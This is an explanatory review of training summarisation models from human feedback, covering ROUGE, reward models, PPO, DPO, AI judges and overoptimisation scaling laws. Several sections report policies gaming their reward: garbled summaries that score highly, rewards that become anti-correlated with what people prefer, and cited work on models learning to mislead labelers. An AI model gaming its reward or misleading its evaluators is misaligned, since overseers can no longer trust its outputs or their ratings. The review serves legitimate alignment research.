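# Human feedback as a reward for summarising long documents, and the limits of local judgments

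## What makes a summary good, and why long documents are hard to judge

In automatic summarisation, a computer program writes a short account of a longer text. Since about 2019, researchers have trained language models to do this with human feedback. People judge a model's summaries, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they preferred. This works most simply when the judges can read the source, such as a forum post or a news article. They often don't have time to read a novel or a long report.

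Suppose a labeler, a person paid to judge summaries, must pick the better of two summaries of Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant*. In the first, a girl called Finn dies in a crash and watches as a ghost while her family and her best friend Maureen, or Mo, cope with what follows. In the second, Mo looks forward to her first ski trip, the camper crashes, and Mo dies, but she appears at a wedding near the end. That looks like a mistake, but one of the two girls is supposed to be a ghost, and a labeler who has not read the novel cannot tell which one.

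A person wrote the first summary and a language model wrote the second, for an OpenAI experiment that Wu, Ouyang and colleagues describe in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Finn is the one who dies in the novel. Labelers who had read the novel gave the first summary 6.3 out of 7 overall and the second 2.0.

### Four criteria

Wu and colleagues gave their labelers written guidelines with three main criteria. A summary has good coverage if everything in it is important and it omits nothing more important. It is faithful, which the guidelines list as accuracy, if everything in it reflects the source. It is coherent if someone reading it without the source would not find it confusing, ambiguous or illogical. A further criterion, abstraction, applies mainly to summaries of long stretches of text, which should where possible describe larger arcs and themes instead of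 listing events. Each labeler decided how much weight to give abstraction.

The human summary of *In an Instant* scored 7.0 for accuracy, 6.7 for coverage and 5.7 for coherence, but only 3.0 for abstraction. It reports what became of each character in turn: the parents reconcile, the sister volunteers at an animal shelter, the brother dies in the cold. The model's summary scored higher for abstraction, at 4.5, but was wrong about who died. This is one book and a few raters, but the overall scores suggest that the raters minded a false plot far more than a list of events.

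A summary can also fail in its coverage. Labelers in the same project complained that a model summary of *A Promised Land*, Barack Obama's memoir, never mentioned his presidency. Someone checking that summary line by line against the book could not trace the omission to any particular line.

Summaries of different lengths are hard to compare because a longer one has room to cover more. Wu and colleagues told labelers to judge each summary by how well it used the length it had, even when comparing one of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) with one of 200.

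No formula combines the criteria into one verdict. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) told labelers to give more weight to clarity and to capturing the essence of the post than to concision and style, and to learn the trade-offs through practice. Labelers also wrote down what they took a summary to mean before they saw the post, because an ambiguous sentence seems clear to someone who already knows the story.

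The criteria have changed little since then. Under the evaluation guidelines in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), raters score informativeness, faithfulness and coherence separately, and must verify every claim against the source. A summary can get the top score for informativeness only if it omits nothing that would change the reader's understanding, which a rater can hardly judge without knowing the source.

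### Word overlap as a target

For years researchers mostly let a computer do the marking. The standard score is ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in *ROUGE* (2004). It counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a reference, meaning a summary of the same text by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs, and ROUGE-L looks for the longest run of words that appear in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. Papers usually report

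F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the summary's words that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the summary.

If the reference is "The camper crash kills Finn", the false sentence "The camper crash kills Mo" matches four of the five words and scores 0.80. The true sentence "Finn dies in a road accident" matches only one word and scores 0.18. The example is contrived, but the weakness is general. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) points out that a correct paraphrase loses marks for using synonyms.

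Researchers graded summaries with ROUGE, and some also trained models on it using reinforcement learning. In this setup, the *policy* is the language model, which chooses a summary one token at a time according to probabilities it has learned. The *reward* is a number assigned to the finished summary. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts the policy's probabilities so that summaries with high rewards become more likely.

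*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) used ROUGE-L as the reward. For each news article, the model produced two summaries, one by sampling words according to their probabilities and one by always choosing the most likely next word. If the sampled summary scored higher against the reference than the other, training made its words more probable, and if it scored lower, less probable. Training this way on a large collection of articles raised the ROUGE-1 score (on a scale of 0 to 100) from 38.30, for a model trained only to imitate human summaries, to 41.16. But on 100 test articles, readers' average rating fell from 6.76 to 4.18 out of 10 for readability and from 7.14 to 6.32 for relevance. One summary of a report on a Formula One race scored 50.00 even though it trailed off into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." The imitation-trained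 model's summary of the same report was clumsy but mostly in sentences, and it scored 41.58.

Paulus and colleagues raised readability to 7.04 by mixing the ROUGE reward with ordinary imitation training, and kept some of the gain in ROUGE. So ROUGE carried some information about quality but could not serve as the only target.

ROUGE also gets less informative as summaries improve. Stiennon and colleagues found that it agreed with their labelers on the better summary about 57% of the time when both summaries came from imitation-trained models, but only about 50%, no better than chance, when both came from a model trained on human feedback. In *SQuALITY*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022) had people rate human and machine summaries of short stories. ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.63 with the ratings across all the summaries, but −0.07 among the machine summaries alone. It could separate human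 summaries from those of the weak models of the day, but was almost no use for comparing the machine summaries with each other.

Summaries are hard to judge partly because there are many good ways to summarise a text. In *References Matter*, Casola and colleagues (2025) scored human summaries against other people's summaries of the same documents and got ROUGE-L averages of only about 25 to 29 out of 100. They also found that changing the reference summaries could change the ranking of the systems being tested. ROUGE still appeared in 79% of the recent summarisation papers they surveyed.

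Training a model to imitate human-written summaries has problems too. Stiennon and colleagues argue that the training objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing the wrong synonym. It also rewards the model for reproducing bad human summaries along with good ones. Their alternative was to show people two summaries of the same post, ask which was better, and build the reward from the answers.

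Many researchers now use a language model to grade summaries, and *LLM-ReSum* (2026) reports that these graders can match human ratings more closely than older metrics do. But that comparison also uses human ratings as the standard, so it doesn't show how far those ratings can be trusted.

### True quality, human judgment and learned reward

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities that are easy to run together. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Applied to summaries, they are these:

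- True quality is how good the summary is. Wen and colleagues write it R* and define it as what developers truly want from the model. In practice they would ask several experts with no time limit.
- Human judgment, R^human, is how good labelers think the summary is under working conditions, usually alone and short of time.
- Learned reward, R^train, is the score that training uses. It normally comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which summary labelers would prefer, because nobody can afford to ask a person about every summary the policy tries.

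True quality is the hardest of these to define. Wen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and programming problems, which have answer keys, but there is no answer key for a summary. Labelers who read whole books for Wu and colleagues agreed on which model summary was better nearly 80% of the time, and the researchers on Stiennon's team agreed with one another only 73% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts. The best available definition of true quality is probably the judgment that careful readers would reach with the whole source and plenty of time, though they would still disagree somewhat.

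Human judgments of a summary can differ from its true quality, as when the labeler guesses wrong about Finn and Mo. This happens with short texts too. Stiennon and colleagues recall that an earlier OpenAI project ended with summaries that its labelers rated highly but its researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon's team responded with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. On a subset of comparisons, their labelers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. These measures help when labelers misunderstand the task, but not when they understand it and haven't read the novel.

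There can be another gap, between human judgment and the learned reward. A reward model is trained on a limited number of comparisons and has to generalize to everything else, so the policy may find summaries that the reward model scores highly but people would reject. The Formula One summary shows the same pattern with ROUGE, although ROUGE is a fixed formula rather than a learned reward. Wen and colleagues consider this gap the less harmful of the two, since people who see the bad output can reject it. When the labelers themselves are fooled, they don't reject it, and a reward model trained on their choices learns their mistake as a preference.

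### What it costs to read the source

Wu and colleagues' labelers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as one of the small tasks into which the team split the work. For a single passage, a labeler needed about two and a half minutes to read, four to write a summary, and one and a half to compare two summaries. The team estimated that in the time needed for 100,000 of these small judgments and summaries, labelers could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

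A labeler who has read a text can judge several summaries of it. Wu and colleagues collected three comparisons per passage, which cut the reading time to about 0.8 minutes per comparison. Doing the same with whole books would mean the model learned from very few of them, and the team found it hard to get several distinct summaries of one book from labelers. For the final test, two labelers had to read each of 40 new books, which at 12 hours a book comes to nearly a thousand hours of reading before anyone rated a summary.

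Judging summaries is expensive even for much shorter texts. Wang and colleagues used stories of 3,000 to 6,000 words, which take 20 to 40 minutes to read. Nobody can check a summary's faithfulness without having read the whole story, so the team had the summary writers review each other's work instead of paying new readers. Costs have stayed high with newer models. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) cites $200 to $250 and ten hours of work to annotate summaries of a single book, not counting the time to read it, and its own human check covered one book.

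### Judging a part at a time

If nobody can afford to judge the whole, people can judge parts, and there are two quite different ways to do so.

In a *step judgment*, a labeler judges the output of a single stage of summarising. The model first summarises short passages of a book, then summarises strings of its own summaries. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) explains the appeal, which is that people work faster from summaries of the parts than from the source text. In the version that Wu and colleagues built, the labeler compares each summary only with the text the model received at that stage. In the later stages, that text consists entirely of earlier summaries. If one of those wrongly said that Mo had died, a final summary that repeated the mistake would still be faithful to everything the labeler saw. Step judgments therefore leave open whether good work at every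 stage, judged in this way, produces a good account of the book.

The other is the *claim judgment*, in which a labeler takes one sentence or claim from the finished summary, such as "the camper crash kills Mo", and looks for support in the source. This would catch the error, but a labeler who finds no support cannot rule out that it is in a chapter nobody read. A claim judgment also cannot detect anything the summary left out, such as a presidency. Wu and colleagues count the accuracy of individual sentences among the easy measures that usually fit the real goal less well. The question is whether judgments of single claims, however many, can be combined into a judgment of the whole summary.

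## How comparisons between summaries become a reward

Researchers must convert people's judgments of a model's summaries into numbers before the model can learn from them. They developed a method for this on news articles and forum posts, which labelers could read in full. Wu and colleagues later applied much the same method to each stage of summarising a book.

### A reward learned from ratings

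*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) replaced ROUGE with a score that is learned from people's ratings and needs no human reference summary. The ratings came from an existing collection of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. Each article had one summary by a person and four by machines, and five crowdworkers had rated each summary on a three-point scale. The team trained a neural network to score a summary, given its article, in line with the ratings. On summaries held back from training, its scores had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the ratings, compared with 0.26 to 0.29 for the common versions of ROUGE.

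They then used the score as a reward. One of their systems picks sentences from an article and rephrases them. When the learned score replaced ROUGE as the reward for picking sentences, readers' average rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20 out of 3, while the ROUGE-1 score fell from 40.9 to 39.2. Only three people rated the summaries, on 20 articles, and the summaries were still not always faithful to the articles. One article reported that the boxer Manny Pacquiao had promised to be on time, but the summary attributed the promise to his opponent, Floyd Mayweather.

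In the same year, an OpenAI team led by Daniel Ziegler trained summarisers on people's choices between summaries, but the models mostly learned to copy from the source text. Stiennon and colleagues built on both projects with larger models and far more data.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Stiennon and colleagues started with language models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which had already learned to predict text from books and the internet. They trained these models to imitate the short summaries, headed "TL;DR", that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Training by imitation is called *behavioural cloning*, and the human summaries are called *demonstrations*. The dataset had 123,169 posts, more than half from a forum about relationships, and the team kept only those with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens.

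Next the team gathered several summaries of each post, some from the imitation-trained model, some from later versions of the policy, and one from the person who wrote the post. Labelers saw two at a time and marked on a nine-point scale which was better and how sure they were. Each choice is a *comparison*, and the published dataset has 64,832 of them. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors for the work and paid them by the hour.

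The reward model was a copy of the imitation-trained model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a post x and a summary y. For each comparison, training adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, other) )

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1, which is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a labeler would choose the first summary. Suppose the preferred summary scores 1.2 and the other 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability is about 0.69 and the loss is about 0.37. If the labeler had chosen the other summary, the same scores would have given a probability of about 0.31 and a loss of about 1.17, and training would have pushed the scores in the opposite direction.

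The loss depends only on the differences between summaries' scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged. The team therefore set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the Reddit users' own summaries averaged 0.

With the reward model fixed, reinforcement learning could begin. The policy started as the imitation-trained model and wrote a million summaries, each of which the reward model scored. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) made summaries that scored better than expected more probable, and others less so, while limiting how far each update could move the policy. The full reward was

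R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ policy(y|x) / start(y|x) ]

where policy(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives the summary and start(y|x) is the probability that the imitation-trained model gives it. The deduction is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of that log ratio over the policy's own summaries. If β is 0.02 and the log ratio is 20, the penalty is 0.4, and a score of 1.2 becomes a reward of 0.8.

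A log ratio of 20 means that the policy is about 485 million times as likely as the starting model to write that exact summary. Over 40 tokens, that makes each token about 1.65 times as likely. In the final run with the 1.3B model, the log ratio averaged 18. The team set β at 0.05, so a log ratio of 20 would have cut the 1.2 in the example to 0.2.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from settling on one way of writing and keeps its summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on. If the penalty is too weak, the policy can increase the learned reward while producing summaries that labelers like less, which is called overoptimisation.

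The team repeated this loop several times. Labelers compared summaries from the newer policies, and the team trained each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.

### One number for the whole summary

The reward model scores a summary once, when it is finished. The KL penalty can be computed token by token, because the log ratio is a sum over tokens, but the learned reward doesn't show which sentences contributed to it.

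In one example from the Reddit data, labelers compared two summaries of a post by a woman who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother had left when she was 14, and she feared she would cry in front of her future mother-in-law. She was also struggling to get her bridal party together. Summary A said that she had doubts about trying on dresses and about whether her bridal party could get things done. Summary B said only that she expected to turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. The researchers considered A inaccurate, since she never says she doubts whether to try on dresses, and B accurate but too narrow. Four labelers chose A and three chose B.

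If the recorded choice is A, the reward model learns to score A above B, but not that the labelers liked A's coverage and put up with its error. When the policy later writes a similar summary that scores well, reinforcement learning makes its false clause more probable along with the rest.

Training on thousands of summaries partly solves this problem, because false clauses will appear in losing summaries as well as winning ones, and the reward model can learn to score them lower. PPO also trains a second network, the value function, to estimate the final reward from an unfinished summary, which helps identify which words made a difference. But the value function learns from the same whole-summary scores. That may be good enough for a summary of one or two sentences, but a page-long summary of a report has many more sentences that could have affected the score, and there are usually far fewer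 labels to learn from.

Böhm and colleagues partly remedied this. Their system built its summary one sentence at a time, so they scored the draft with and without each new sentence and used the difference as that sentence's reward. This divides the credit among the sentences, but it assumes that a score learned from finished summaries also works for unfinished ones.

### Results on posts and news

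In the main test, labelers compared each model's summaries with the ones the Reddit users had written. They preferred the summaries from the feedback-trained 1.3B model 61% of the time, and those from an imitation-trained model ten times its size 43% of the time.

The 6.7B feedback model did better still, at about 70%, partly because its summaries were longer. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the model learned to write close to the 48-token limit. To correct for this, the team fitted a statistical model that predicted labelers' choices from which systems had written the two summaries and the ratio of their lengths. Setting the lengths equal in this model lowered the figure from 70% to 65%, according to OpenAI. Length accounted for about a third of the 6.7B feedback model's lead over the imitation-trained model of the same size.

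Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on separate criteria. Training on feedback improved the scores on all of them, and coverage improved most. Of the 6.7B feedback model's summaries, 45% got a perfect overall score, compared with 20% of the imitation-trained model's and 23% of the Reddit users'. Beating the Reddit users is a modest achievement because they were adding a line to their own posts, and OpenAI acknowledged that better human summaries were possible.

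The team also tried the models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, without any further training. The labelers' average ratings were:

| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Overall rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model imitating Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model with feedback on Reddit summaries | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model imitating news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
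| Human reference summary | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The feedback model came close to a model trained on news, with summaries little more than half as long, so the labelers' preferences about Reddit posts had taught it something about summarising in general. The human references were again a weak benchmark, since labelers rated the article's first three sentences higher. The researchers examined the worst cases and found that many references added facts that were not in the article or left out a key point, probably because readers of the original page would have seen that point in the headline.

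Tests of the reward model on texts that the labelers had read suggest that it responded to content. When the team swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. On the news summaries, it agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, about as often as labelers agreed with one another.

### Why comparisons

Labelers could have rated each summary instead, as they did in the final evaluation. But people use scales differently, so a strict labeler's 4 may be a generous labeler's 6. In a comparison, the same person judges both summaries, so the strictness cancels out. Stiennon and colleagues defend their choice only briefly, citing research on evaluating dialogue. Böhm and colleagues had already tested a similar choice. They used one set of ratings to train some reward models to reproduce the numbers and others only to put pairs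 of summaries in the right order. The models trained on order generally did better, but for the best network the rank correlation rose only from 0.487 to 0.505. Comparisons therefore seem to have been a sensible choice, but not a decisive one.

Comparisons are faster to collect than demonstrations. Wu and colleagues' labelers could compare two summaries of a passage in less than half the time it took to write one. Comparisons can also teach a model to write better summaries than the labeler could, since recognising a good summary is easier than writing one.

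But the Reddit experiment did not test this fairly. The imitation-trained models learned from whatever Reddit users had written, while the feedback models also had thousands of hours of work by trained labelers. Stiennon and colleagues say that paying labelers to spend as long writing good demonstrations would have been too expensive. So their results don't show how much of the gain came from using comparisons and how much from better data.

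*Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2024) provides somewhat more direct evidence. The team trained Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) in several ways and scored its summaries from 0 to 1, averaging four criteria. The model scored 0.648 before this training. Training it to imitate the human summaries that came with the datasets lowered the score to 0.613, and training it to imitate the best of 13 machine summaries of each document left the score almost unchanged, at 0.651. Training on pairs of better and worse summaries raised it to 0.723. A Llama model chose the pairs and a Llama model did the scoring, which may have favoured the last method, but the team reports the same overall trends with GPT-4o as the scorer.

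### When labelers disagree

Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points), so the labelers were not necessarily the more consistent group. Both figures come from pairs of summaries written by the small imitation-trained model. Two labelers agreed 72% of the time across the whole training set, but only about 60% of the time (±6 points) on pairs from the 6.7B feedback model. Agreement is expected to fall as a policy improves, because a better policy rarely writes an obviously bad summary and the choices get harder.

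With this loss, disagreement among labelers narrows the gap between the two summaries' scores. If many labelers judged the wedding-dress pair and split four to three for summary A, the loss would be lowest when the reward model gave A a 4/7 chance of being preferred, a score gap of log(4/3), or about 0.29. An even split would give no gap, and a unanimous vote would push the scores apart for as long as training went on. So random disagreement mostly weakens the reward. More labels reduce the noise, but they do not correct a mistake that most labelers share.

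Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair of summaries so they could cover more pairs, even though taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Labels that labelers were unsure about were less useful than confident ones, but including them still made the reward model more accurate.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied this more closely using pairs from the same dataset that several people had judged. Labelers split 11 to 11 on one pair, about whether a road trip should revisit childhood places, and voted 22 to 0 on another, about a woman dating a married man. Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement levels, and one chosen at random.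 They trained a reward model on each set and tested how well it predicted people's choices on 1,267 other pairs.

The model trained on the spread was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor's explanation is that people agree when one summary is obviously bad, so a reward model that sees only such pairs may learn only superficial signs of quality. Against experts' ratings of news summaries, the model trained on the spread did best for coherence and relevance, with rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.74. But for factual consistency, the closest of their criteria to faithfulness, its correlation was 0.35, while the model trained on the highest agreement reached 0.75. People may agree about factual errors once they notice them. If so, a team that cares most about faithfulness might want more of the pairs that people agree on, though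 one experiment with 2,000 pairs per model is weak evidence for this.

### Training without a separate reward model

Reinforcement learning was the expensive part of the pipeline. For the 6.7B model it took about 320 GPU-days, meaning the work of one graphics processor for 320 days. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip it, along with the reward model. The method, usually called DPO, starts from a known result. For any reward r, the policy that earns the most after the KL penalty is

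best(y|x) = start(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

In words, the best policy takes the starting model's probabilities and raises those of summaries with high rewards. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would mean adding up over every possible summary of the post, which is impractical. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[ best(y|x) / start(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

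The reward-model loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two summaries of the same post. Z(x) is the same for both, so it drops out when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that applies directly to the policy:

loss = −log σ( β log[ policy(preferred|x) / start(preferred|x) ] − β log[ policy(other|x) / start(other|x) ] )

At the start of training, both log ratios are 0, the predicted preference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and, after some training, the log ratio is 5 for the preferred summary and −3 for the other. The difference is 8, and multiplying it by 0.1 gives 0.8. This is the same gap as in the earlier example, so the predicted preference is again about 0.69 and the loss 0.37. Each update makes the preferred summary more probable and the other less probable. The changes are larger for pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly.

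Rafailov and colleagues tried this on the Reddit comparisons with a 6-billion-parameter model. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO summaries beat the Reddit users' own about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose the DPO summary 58% of the time. On news articles, again judged by GPT-4, DPO summaries beat the human references 36% of the time, against 26% for PPO. Imitating only the winning summary of each pair barely improved on the starting model, so the losing summaries were evidently useful.

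DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas a reward model can score any new summary the policy generates. DPO also doesn't assign credit within a summary, since each label still covers the whole text. But it is simple and takes relatively little compute, and summarisation researchers have widely adopted it. *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026) lists variants that account for how strongly the judge preferred one summary, or that correct for length.

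Researchers still use PPO. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) still used the Reddit posts as a test. Its PPO-trained models beat the imitation-trained models they started from in 64% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model and on which of two AI judges compared them.

### Preferences from AI judges

The larger change since 2020 is who compares the summaries. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues replaced the human labelers with PaLM 2, a large Google language model (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They gave it a Reddit post, two summaries and instructions like those a labeler would get, and asked for its reasoning. Then they recorded the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as the better summary. The order of the summaries affected the answer, so they asked again with the order reversed and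 averaged the results. They trained the reward model on these probabilities instead of human choices.

People preferred summaries from the model trained with AI comparisons to those from an imitation-trained model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained with human comparisons. When people compared summaries from the AI-feedback and human-feedback models directly, they split evenly. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. They also tried replacing the reward model with a language model that rated each summary from 1 to 10 during training, and people preferred the resulting summaries to the imitation-trained model's 74% of the time.

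PaLM 2 agreed with the human labelers on 78% of pairs, which Lee and colleagues compared with the 73% to 77% agreement among people. The comparison favors PaLM 2 because they measured its agreement only on pairs where the human labeler had been confident, and those are easier. The even split between the finished summaries is better evidence that AI labels were an adequate substitute for human ones, at least for short posts.

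Several recent summarisation projects train on preferences that no person has expressed:

- *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has GPT-4.1 choose between two summaries of a recording, discards pairs without a clear winner and trains on the rest with DPO. The aim is to remove invented facts and repeated phrases that earlier stages of training had encouraged.
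- *SUMFORU* (2025) summarises product reviews for particular kinds of shopper. A large open-weight model, Qwen3, compares candidate summaries and turns the results into scores, which serve as the reward for PPO.
- *TrueBrief* (2026) makes the losing summaries artificially by having errors put into them, so that the model learns to prefer the faithful version.
- *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) builds its pairs from several automatic measures of faithfulness and also trains with DPO.

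Cost is an obvious reason to use an AI judge instead of people. Song and colleagues cite an earlier project that paid over $30,000 for detailed human feedback on 2,025 summaries. They had Llama 3 judge about 125,000 instead. When it gave each summary an overall mark out of 5, it rated almost everything by modern language models at 4 or above, so a model trained on the resulting pairs learned little beyond a preference for modern models' summaries over those by older models. When the judge instead checked each sentence for faithfulness and counted how many key facts the summary included, the marks varied more and the training worked much better. Human evaluators found 98% of the resulting model's sentences faithful, up from 90% before training, and its coverage of key facts rose from 64% to 70%.

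The team averaged the scores for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness and trained on which summary in each pair scored higher, so the detailed checks were still reduced to one preference per pair. In automated tests, training on one score alone could lower another. A model trained only for completeness became slightly less faithful, and one trained only for conciseness went from covering 58% of the key facts to 49%. PPO did worse than DPO on the same data and left the model slightly worse than before training. The team suggests this was probably because the reward model could not learn to predict the combined score well. Their judge could process only 8,000 tokens at a time, so they left out longer documents.

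## When the learned reward stops tracking what people prefer

A reward model whose scores usually match labelers' preferences can still be a poor training target, because the policy may learn to produce summaries that the reward model scores too highly. Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize a policy against a reward model before this became a problem.

### Pushing the reward too far

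The team trained a range of policies against an earlier version of their 1.3B reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths. In three runs against this reward model, penalty coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 led to KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0. Labelers then compared summaries from policies across the range with those the Reddit users had written.

At first, labelers' preference for the policy's summaries rose with the learned reward. With more training, the reward model kept predicting improvement, but labelers liked the summaries less. Eventually, the learned reward became anti-correlated with labelers' preferences.

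One of the overtrained policies reached a KL divergence of 250 from the starting model, which makes each token of a 48-token summary about 180 times as likely, on average, as under that model. Whatever the post is about, its summaries repeat odd phrases such as "stubbornly postponees", "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and "pls halp". A reader can still make out the rough gist of each post. The reward model had seen nothing like these summaries in training, so its high scores were poor evidence of quality.

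ROUGE was a worse target than the reward model. The team compared them using best-of-n, a method that needs no reinforcement learning. The starting model wrote n summaries of a post, for values of n up to 2,048, and the team kept the one with the highest score. Labelers' preference for the chosen summaries peaked at a smaller n, and at a much lower level, when the score was ROUGE than when it came from a reward model.

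Wu and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem in their work on summarising books. When they started a new round of reinforcement learning from the previous round's policy, the model increasingly opened summaries with a character's name and the word "reflects". After that, they started each round from the latest model trained by imitation.

### A formula for the rise and fall

Mapping this curve in detail would take a huge number of human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers to a broad range of written instructions. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and measured how the gold score changed.

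Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score closely followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

Here α mostly determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β mostly determines how soon it starts to fall. Both depend on the reward model and its training data. The table shows the reinforcement learning curve for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4.

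| KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 1.68 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 150 | 12.2 | −0.03 |
| 250 | 15.8 | −1.65 |

The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), which here corresponds to a KL divergence of about 20. Stopping too early is safer than stopping too late. For any positive α and β, a policy with a quarter of the peak's KL divergence has 85% of the peak gain, one with four times the peak's KL divergence has 61%, and one with about 7.4 times has none.

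Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Random error in the reward model cannot explain the downturn by itself. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Then choosing answers with higher scores raises true quality by half as much as the score, on average, and the gain never reverses. Gao and colleagues think the downturn happens mainly because the policy's answers move outside the range the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

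Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimising against them degraded the gold score less. Policy size made little difference, with the gold score peaking at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The KL penalty made training settle earlier, but the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without it, so stopping sooner would have had the same effect. The team cautions that this result may depend on their training settings.

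Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes looks more promising. If a team splits the same total distance d into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. In the worked example, two rounds would raise the gain at a KL divergence of 100 from 0.79 to 3.56. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

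The gold model is also an imperfect substitute for people. One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model's top choice among 10 answers was "A sponge", which the gold model scored 0.48. Its top choice among 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which scored −0.34. But its top choice among 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model scored that 0.55, higher than the sponge. The experiment also leaves out cases where the labelers themselves are wrong, because it treats the gold model's choices as correct by definition.

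### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the peak, but they found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best attainable gain grows roughly as

√( min(log M, K) )

The reasoning is that M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and a policy can do no better than pick the best of them. If quality follows a bell curve, the expected gain of the best of n random answers over the average grows only as the square root of log n. By this rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by about 41%. The rule also implies that a team with few comparisons should keep its policy close to the starting model.

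Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, but a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. The exact shape of the curve is therefore uncertain, but the returns clearly diminish. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule on human preferences. In Stiennon and colleagues' human data, each doubling of the number of comparisons added only about 1.1 percentage points to the reward model's accuracy.

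A project on whole books might struggle to collect even a few thousand comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Wu and colleagues estimated that their labelers would have had time to summarise at most about 2,000 books.

### What the reward model had learned

Stiennon and colleagues also looked for mistakes that a policy might exploit. They asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. The 6.7B model did so 82.8% of the time. Other people, who didn't know which version had been edited, chose the edited one 84.1% of the time.

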